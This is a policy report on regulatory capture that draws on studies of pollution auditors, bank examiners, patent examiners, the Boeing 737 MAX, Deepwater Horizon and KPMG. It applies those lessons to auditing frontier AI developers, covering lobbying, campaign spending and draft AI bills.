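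The FDA's most celebrated reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for more data, while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more from missing good medicines than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

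His estimate is open to dispute. Fewer new drugs were also appearing in other countries, and some of the missing American ones may have had little value. The argument about blame is stronger, because the agency's behaviour changed when the people who were waiting became visible. In 1988 AIDS patients and their supporters protested at its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and officials soon issued rules to speed up reviews for life-threatening diseases. More recently, critics have accused the agency of approving drugs too easily. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its own outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence of benefit too weak.

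Real examiners can also ask for another test, an option the numerical example leaves out. This protects them from both kinds of blame for a while, because they have neither approved a dangerous product nor rejected a good one. Kelsey used this tactic well, but a nervous official can use it to put off a decision indefinitely.

A strict agency may still be under the industry's influence. An established company can meet repeated demands for more tests with some money and a few months' delay, but the same demands can put a small rival out of business. Stigler would have looked at who gained and suspected that the large company wanted the demands. Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that the company had done anything to bring them about.

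## Evidence on capture from banking, aviation, pollution control and other fields

It is hard to prove that a regulator went easy on a company, because nobody knows what a stricter regulator would have found. The best studies address this by comparing two judgments of the same thing. In an Indian experiment, engineers remeasured factories' pollution a few days after the auditors did, and in American banking, state and federal examiners take turns rating the same banks. Disaster investigations describe in more detail how examiners and companies dealt with each other, but they cover failures, so they can't show how often the same arrangements work.

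### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the state's pollution board. The safeguards looked good on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, each of its teams could take on at most 15 factories a year, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

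In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) examined whether auditors reported honestly under this system and whether better incentives would change their reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

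The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
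3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59 per cent of them above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent.

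Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. Dishonest reporting was therefore not limited to a few crooked firms that the new system happened to exclude.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the board saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to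 about a tenth of the factories. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. Capping their readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four, and 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The changes also depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. If auditors were paid more without back-checks, they could keep the extra money and invent the numbers as before. If they were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of the work.

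Some results hint at the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, assuming nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, where they had not expected a back-check.

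Gujarat then adopted part of the package. According to J-PAL, the state has used software to assign auditors at random since March 2015, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require double-checks of auditors' work. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits that a project's own developer assigns. At the end of 2025 the ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme. The trial doesn't show how well random assignment works without the other changes.

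The problem of client-paid auditors in Indian textile mills also appears in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies' debt, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### The same bank under two examiners

A state-chartered American bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the smaller, healthy ones, every 12 or 18 months. The calendar determines whose turn it is, so neither supervisor should systematically examine the banks when they are in worse condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to test whether the two apply the same rules equally strictly. It covered examinations from 1996 to 2010, each of which gave the bank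 a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that lowered a bank's rating to 3 or worse. State examiners made more of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

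Several findings suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal examiners too harsh. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and banks did not lend less under federal examiners. Banks were also more likely to become "problem banks" later if federal examiners had rated them much worse than state examiners had. This last result is weaker evidence, because a problem bank is by definition one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. All these links are correlations, and a common cause could explain both the rating gaps and the banks' problems.

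In the study, state examiners were softer than federal ones, and the gap between their ratings was about 50% wider where local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials apparently did not want to close or shrink a local bank when jobs were already scarce. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter. Measures of state corruption explained very little of the leniency.

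An official who spares a bank to protect local jobs is not captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition, unless the bank persuaded him to do it. But capture is hard to measure well enough to rule out. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in a 2012 draft of the same study that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, they found no support for corruption as a cause. State supervisors were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay them higher fees. These banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the fees may not be the reason.

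The rotation also excluded the biggest banks, some of which could choose their supervisor. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its federal regulators became more critical. The same office also supervised Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the failure partly on regulators who disagreed and acted late.

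### Where examiners go next

Studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, disagree about whether the hope of an industry job makes officials softer or stricter.

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked examiners' decisions to their later jobs. According to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, a note by the patent attorney firm Boult, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms that file patents. These examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

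Examiners were also lenient towards other firms they might plausibly have joined, which Tabakovic and Wollmann identified by location. This makes it less likely that examiners simply liked firms that did good work and later joined them. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. The patents they granted to favoured firms were also broader, and later inventors cited them less often, which suggests lower quality. These results are hard to explain unless examiners were hoping for jobs, though the study could not observe anyone's intentions.

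Research on financial regulators is more favourable to the revolving door. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases over false accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private firms had pursued their cases more aggressively. The researchers concluded that these lawyers were building or advertising their skill, but they also found some signs of favouritism among lawyers in the Washington office. The sample included only cases that the SEC had brought, so it left out any that lawyers had dropped.

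*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, traces bank regulators' careers through a large sample of publicly available CVs. More regulators left for the industry in booms, and agencies found it increasingly hard to keep staff. Movement in both directions was higher when regulators were taking more enforcement action. This pattern fits better with banks hiring people who understand the rules, who are in greater demand when enforcement is tough, than with banks rewarding leniency. If so, regulators might have a self-interested reason to make the rules complicated. The data cover staff flows across states and over time, so they can't show whether a particular examiner favoured a particular bank.

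Counting how many officials move between an agency and the industry it regulates does little to show whether the agency has been captured. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* cites 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent clients before the commission, but gives no proof that anyone traded favours. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) surveys research on such moves and finds that whether the revolving door does harm depends on the agency.

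One likely reason the results conflict is that officials differ in who sees their work. An SEC lawyer who wins a difficult fraud case does so in public, against lawyers from firms that might hire him. A patent examiner handles hundreds of applications, and a generous decision on one immediately benefits the applicant's law firm but is noticed by few other people.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. The manufacturer pays their salaries. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its staff worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

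Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

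Boeing later gave the software more power and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn this until after the first crash. They had already agreed to let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

The committee also reported that, in an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing, overruling the agency's own specialists on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after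 the analysis.

This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most. Manufacturers had lobbied for years for the FAA to delegate more, and Congress passed a law expanding delegation in the same month as the first crash. But delegation does not always lead to disaster. The FAA had relied on it for decades, and from 2009 until early 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The bigger problem with the MAX was that the FAA had delegated so much that it no longer understood the part of the design involved in the crashes. In December 2020 Congress tightened the system and gave the agency a say in choosing the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

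### The offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had two conflicting jobs. It collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies that drilled in federal waters, and it regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history.

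In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one revenue office in Colorado had taken gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs or had sex with industry employees. A second report, published weeks after the explosion, covered a district office in Louisiana, where one inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it and reported no violations. This is much more direct evidence of a conflict of interest than a study of career patterns can provide, but neither office had approved BP's well.

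The presidential commission on the spill blamed more ordinary failings. Inspectors lacked training in deepwater drilling, and no federal rule covered how to carry out or interpret a crucial pressure test, which the crew misread on the evening of the explosion. Days earlier, the agency had taken less than 90 minutes to approve a late change to BP's plan for closing the well. BP's approved plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live there.

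The Minerals Management Service's weak oversight of offshore drilling was partly due to a lack of resources. In 2010 an Interior Department review counted one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five off the Pacific coast. The agency's budget had reached a low in the 1990s, just as companies were moving into deep water. Industry influence is easier to see in the rules. In 1991 the agency proposed requiring every operator to adopt a safety management plan. The industry objected and promised to do so voluntarily, and the plans became mandatory only after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The department also broke up the agency after the disaster, so that the officials who collected revenue from drilling no longer oversaw its safety.

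### Examiners stationed at banks and nuclear plants

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. The New York Fed kept teams of examiners inside the largest Wall Street firms. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them current or former Federal Reserve staff.

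Beim's interviewees described examiners who depended on the firms for information and did not want to upset them. Staff who disagreed with a colleague's judgement often kept quiet, and repeated rounds of agreement weakened strong criticisms in reports. One person told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report is unusually frank for an internal document. But Beim relied on interviews conducted after a crisis, when people were looking for explanations, and he had no comparison group of banks without resident teams. Supervisors who only visited banks had also missed the crisis.

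The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually two per site. They walk through the plant, watch tests and check equipment against written technical limits. The commission bars them from owning shares in the companies they oversee and generally limits each posting to seven years.

These precautions were not enough at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 commission staff suspected that parts of the reactor's lid might be cracked and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. When workers inspected the lid in March, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel. A lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's cooling water.

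The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay, though the commission's chairman disputed this. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits at the plant and had not followed them up, but headquarters made the decision to wait. Rules on shareholdings and job rotation do not stop senior officials from worrying about the company's costs.

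Nobody has tested in an experiment whether embedded examiners are better than visiting ones. The nuclear inspectors have an advantage because much of what they check has a written limit, while the bank examiners had to judge whether managers understood their own risks. State and federal bank examiners disagreed most on that kind of judgement.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit American companies. Each year the board picks a sample of a firm's audits to review and keeps the list secret for as long as possible, so the firm can't tidy up those files first.

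KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired an official from the board, who brought confidential inspection lists with him. KPMG obtained more lists over the next two years, some from a board employee who hoped to work at the firm. Senior partners then had staff reopen the listed audits and fix the records before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned in advance that the board would inspect one of her audits and reported the leak.

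KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million when the SEC published its findings in June 2019. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, including some on ethics. The board's inspection standards had not changed, and most of its inspectors had done nothing wrong. But a few people with access to the list of audits to be inspected made the results misleading, because the board could no longer treat those audits as typical of KPMG's work.

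### What carries over to AI

The table compares some of these fields with frontier AI on the points that affect how far the lessons apply.

| Field | Who or what the examiners judge | Can a second examiner check the finding? | How often does failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution in Gujarat | 473 factories | Yes, with instruments, within days | Whenever somebody measures |
| State-chartered banks | Thousands of banks | Partly, by comparing ratings | In recessions, when banks fail |
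| Patents | Over a million applications | Partly, through later citations | Over several years |
| Large American airliners | One dominant manufacturer | Yes, but at great expense | Rarely |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Often for a hacking test, much less for a judgement about safeguards | Rarely for the worst harms |

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, so random assignment could send an auditor to a factory it had no reason to please. If three auditors shared six AI developers, each would soon be assigned to every developer again and might avoid offending any of them. AI is closer to aviation, where the FAA could not easily punish Boeing without hurting the only American company that makes large airliners. The US government may be similarly reluctant to punish its leading AI developers.

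Capture is also harder to detect when an agency oversees few firms. Agarwal and colleagues had 15 years of bank examinations to compare, and Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million patent applications. An AI audit body might complete a few dozen reviews a year, each of a model quite unlike those from two years before. Even a large bias in favour of one developer could stay hidden for a long time among the ordinary differences between models.

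An AI audit body would have even more trouble keeping up with changes than the FAA and the drilling agency did, because AI systems can change so fast. The FAA lost track of MCAS when Boeing changed it during development, and the drilling agency's inspectors fell behind when companies moved into deeper water. A frontier developer can alter a model's tools or filters in an afternoon. If only the developer's staff follow each change, the audit body will end up relying on them, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, even if the law does not provide for delegation.

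The shortage of experts makes delegation and the revolving door more likely, but the career studies don't predict whether AI examiners would be strict or lenient. If the examiners' reports remained confidential, the developer would be almost the only possible employer who knew how strict an examiner had been. This is closer to the situation at the patent office than to an SEC trial. But a developer may have more use for a strict examiner than a law firm does.

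The biggest difference from Gujarat is that the harm is rare but extreme, so years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that an auditor is careful. Suppose that the models a careful auditor clears have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and those a careless auditor clears have a 1 per cent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 99 per cent with the careful auditor and 90 per cent with the careless one. Someone who initially thought an auditor equally likely to be careful or careless would still put the chance of carelessness at about 48 per cent after those ten years. In Gujarat, by contrast, ten back-checks at randomly chosen factories under the old system would have had about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one false pass.

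An AI audit body could check some of its findings by having a second team repeat a hacking test, which gives a result without waiting for a real attack. A second opinion on a developer's safeguards would be less conclusive, as the disagreements between state and federal bank examiners suggest.

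## How exposed AI oversight is to capture

The United States has no AI audit body with binding powers for companies to capture, but they can already influence the people drafting the laws and the officials who test models under voluntary agreements. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers both groups, though hardly any of the documented cases meet all three of its conditions. Most are ordinary influence, and some of the more troubling ones concern the White House.

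For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies shaping which questions politicians discussed, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Their accounts are informed opinion and do not show that a company changed any particular decision. The study also predates AI companies circulating their own bills and AI investors paying for election campaigns.

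### Companies that write the rules

Anthropic wrote the AEGIS Act, a draft federal law that would let a court halt a model at the Commerce Department's request. The company showed the draft to a few congressional offices, and the public learned of it in October 2026 only because someone gave a copy to the press. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said officials had wanted to see the company's June policy proposals written as a bill.

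CNA reported that the draft would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. That rule would stop a developer from paying for a favourable result, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a flat $5 million a year, and a client normally stays for three more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, it costs the evaluator 0.3 × $15 million, or $4.5 million, in expected fees. That is nearly a year's fees from the client, even though the payment for each report is fixed.

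Developers would pay their auditors under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, but the Act would require those auditors to be licensed, while Anthropic's bill would only require them to register. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called licensing the bare minimum. Without it, he expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". His comments appear with those of other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the AI newsletter thezvi. Bullock had made the same argument in July, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), about Illinois's audit law, which also lets companies pay their auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

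Overall, he thought the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He liked that it would keep evaluators on permanently and give them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does. But he thought it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write regulations.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, was much harsher. He argued that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, and it made suspension very difficult for the federal government. Officials would have to show that nothing short of suspension would prevent a catastrophe, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer.

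Cimino conceded some of this in his reply, which the same newsletter reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. It was also considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". He defended the court's role, arguing that officials could abuse a power to halt models, and noted that the draft's harm threshold came from California law.

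The point about abuse, which Bullock also made, deserves some weight because the Commerce Department had suspended two of Anthropic's models in June without publishing its reasons. But it does not explain why evaluators should go unlicensed. The draft was also narrower than the company's own proposals. Quartz (2026) listed four catastrophic risks in the June framework. One of them, the use of AI to speed up AI development, is not among the draft's grounds for blocking a model.

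All this is ordinary influence. Anthropic asked for a law that would suit it in several respects, and nobody has yet adopted it. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she summarised a month after the leak, departed from that proposal by letting states keep stricter laws. It would look more like capture if Congress concluded that the public needed licensing and then dropped it under pressure from developers.

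On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint asking Congress to copy the main safety duties from state laws into federal law, override those state laws, and require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation ran late. In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan pointed out that the evaluation would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work.

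Khan's most important objection concerns the tests, which OpenAI wanted CAISI to design with developers, using measurements the developers supplied. Whoever designs the measure of a dangerous ability largely decides which models count as dangerous, so a company could gain more from a favorable benchmark than from a clause in the statute. Few outsiders would notice, because the law would look neutral. Khan accepts that officials need the industry's expertise, but she would have them publish the testing methods, get independent experts to check them, and keep the final say over the text.

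She also asked why Congress should build a private auditing industry to examine about five companies. Other federal schemes use private assessors because the government has too many products to check. With so few developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, and no company would pay its own assessor. She acknowledged that the workload could grow as developers release more versions, but her question is a fair challenge that also applies to the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS Act.

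The timing of the blueprint's parts would matter too. Congress can override state laws the day a bill passes, but CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control. Until then, developers would be free of the state laws without yet facing working federal rules. They would gain from the delay, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI planned it. The blueprint also asks for more money and faster hiring at CAISI, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't want a weak tester, though this is weaker evidence when the tester can't stop a release.

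Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the industry has no need to capture rules that it created. This usefully corrects the picture of an honest agency that companies later corrupt. But writing the first draft does not by itself give companies control of the law, because lawmakers have plenty of other drafts and advice to choose from. On 16 September, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

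The European Union provides better evidence that a company's request preceded a change in the text. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that *Time* obtained from the European Commission. In them, OpenAI argued in 2022 that lawmakers should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that treated them as inherently high-risk and gave them fewer duties.

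The case is strong evidence that lobbying succeeded, but it doesn't fully establish capture. The documents show what OpenAI wanted, and the text moved towards it. They don't establish how much OpenAI contributed, since Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, or that the change hurt the public. The change may have been reasonable, because a model that can write both poems and phishing emails fits badly into a law organised around particular uses. The final Act of 2024 also added the duties for models with systemic risk that the AI Office now enforces.

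### Money for lobbyists and candidates

Federal lobbying by AI companies reached record levels in 2026. The table combines figures from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | For comparison |
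|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | The most of any big technology company that quarter |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $640,000 in the whole of 2024 |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Slightly over $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Under $1 million in every quarter before 2026 |

The four companies together spent about $11.7 million on lobbying in three months, more than CAISI receives in a year. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia counts its lobbying under a different legal definition from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the totals include subjects such as 6G networks and copyright. But some of the money went on matters close to auditing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the Commerce Department, whose staff test their models. OpenAI lobbied the department, Congress, the White House and others about cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models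 and about safety oversight. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the department and the White House in the spring, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said AI companies' lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about seeking government support for the industry. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays her comment from the Financial Times. But meetings and position papers are a normal part of lawmaking, and the spending totals do not show whether officials changed their minds.

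Campaign spending was much larger. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, two networks of super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its most important backer is Anthropic.

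Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the non-profit associated with the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit could not spend the gift on elections. But money that pays for a group's other work can free its other donors' money for campaigns.

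The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted $21.3 million in total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost.

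The money may still have bought influence despite these results. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future favoured safe seats. Campaign-finance observers told him that the public had turned against the industry, so its support had become a liability. But spending on a candidate who is certain to win can also earn gratitude from someone who will vote on legislation. The advertisements also don't need to persuade anybody about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about issues such as immigration and the economy. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may be deterred, as intended, from sponsoring an audit bill.

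Supporters of regulation outspent opponents by almost two to one in the Bores race, although Brendan Steinhauser, whose organisation campaigns for AI safety, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. It would be more accurate to complain that money from AI fortunes funded both sides. People who worry about dangerous models but distrust Anthropic's preferred remedies had no comparable source of money.

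Campaign spending also counts as ordinary influence for now, although the sums are unusually large. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, which is roughly what many of Leading the Future's donors would prefer. But Congress had not passed one before the network existed either, and the parties disagree about state laws for reasons unrelated to its spending. Members' votes in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if some who favoured mandatory audits before receiving the network's help later oppose them.

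### Whether large developers want to shut out rivals

Under Stigler's theory, a different motive for this activity would be to keep small competitors out. For that to be true, audits must have a high fixed cost, small rivals must have to pay it, and large developers must support the rules for that reason. The claim is popular with opponents of AI regulation, and the first condition is plausible.

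If complying with an audit law cost every covered developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company earning $40 billion and 3.3 per cent from one earning $600 million. The smaller company would have more reason to complain.

A start-up earning $5 million, however, would pay nothing under any of the main federal proposals. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or research spending exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act has its own company-size thresholds. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that SB 53 also aims to spare smaller providers.

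High thresholds answer most, but not all, of the objection. Khan compares the audit duty to a tollbooth that a company reaches just as it tries to join the leading group. The duty would weigh most on developers just above the threshold, which are also the most likely to challenge the leaders. Rules could also exclude rivals in ways unrelated to the cost of paperwork. For example, a law that made it very hard to publish a model's weights would hurt developers whose business depends on open models, however rich they were. Such a rule might still be justified, because nobody can recall published weights.

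The companies' positions fit the theory badly. If audits protected large developers, most of them should want audits. Yet Anthropic supported the AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts economic bill while OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The theory predicts opposition to regulation from Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many start-ups, but not from Brockman. OpenAI has also moved away from licensing, the most exclusionary idea. Sam Altman proposed licensing the most capable models in 2023, but the company's 2026 blueprint would not let officials block a model.

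Anthropic still fits the theory best. It has supported California's law, the Massachusetts provisions and a federal law, and it may favour rules that it already follows because they would cost its large rivals more. Bullock observes that xAI's safety framework is cursory but still meets California's requirement to publish one. A minimum standard of quality would require more work from xAI but hardly any from Anthropic. However, the AEGIS draft contains neither expensive licences for auditors nor broad powers to block new models. Those measures would keep competitors out far more effectively than the draft does, so excluding them is probably not Anthropic's main aim.

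Anthropic could want both safer models and an advantage over xAI, and we can't tell from its public statements how much each motive matters. Evidence from the whole industry points more clearly to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. When developers disagree with safety groups, they usually ask for fewer duties, weaker enforcement or the removal of state laws. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study were also mainly worried about this kind of capture. The agency's designers should therefore worry more about an audit that does too little than about one that start-ups can't afford.

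### Testers who need the companies' help

Official testers depend on developers for access to models. CAISI and the British institute get this access by agreement, so a developer that disliked a report could, without threatening anyone, be slower to provide its next model or provide a less useful version of it. Outside testers are in the same position. Anthropic has announced that it gives METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's. That should let METR find much more than it could through a customer's account, but Anthropic chose to grant the access and can end it.

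An evaluator that refuses payment from AI developers can still depend on them for other resources. METR has long said that it does not charge developers for evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits. Computing power would probably not be the main constraint for a state tester. Khan notes that running a finished model costs little compared with training one, and that an agency with $100 million a year would struggle more to pay scarce experts and build classified computing facilities.

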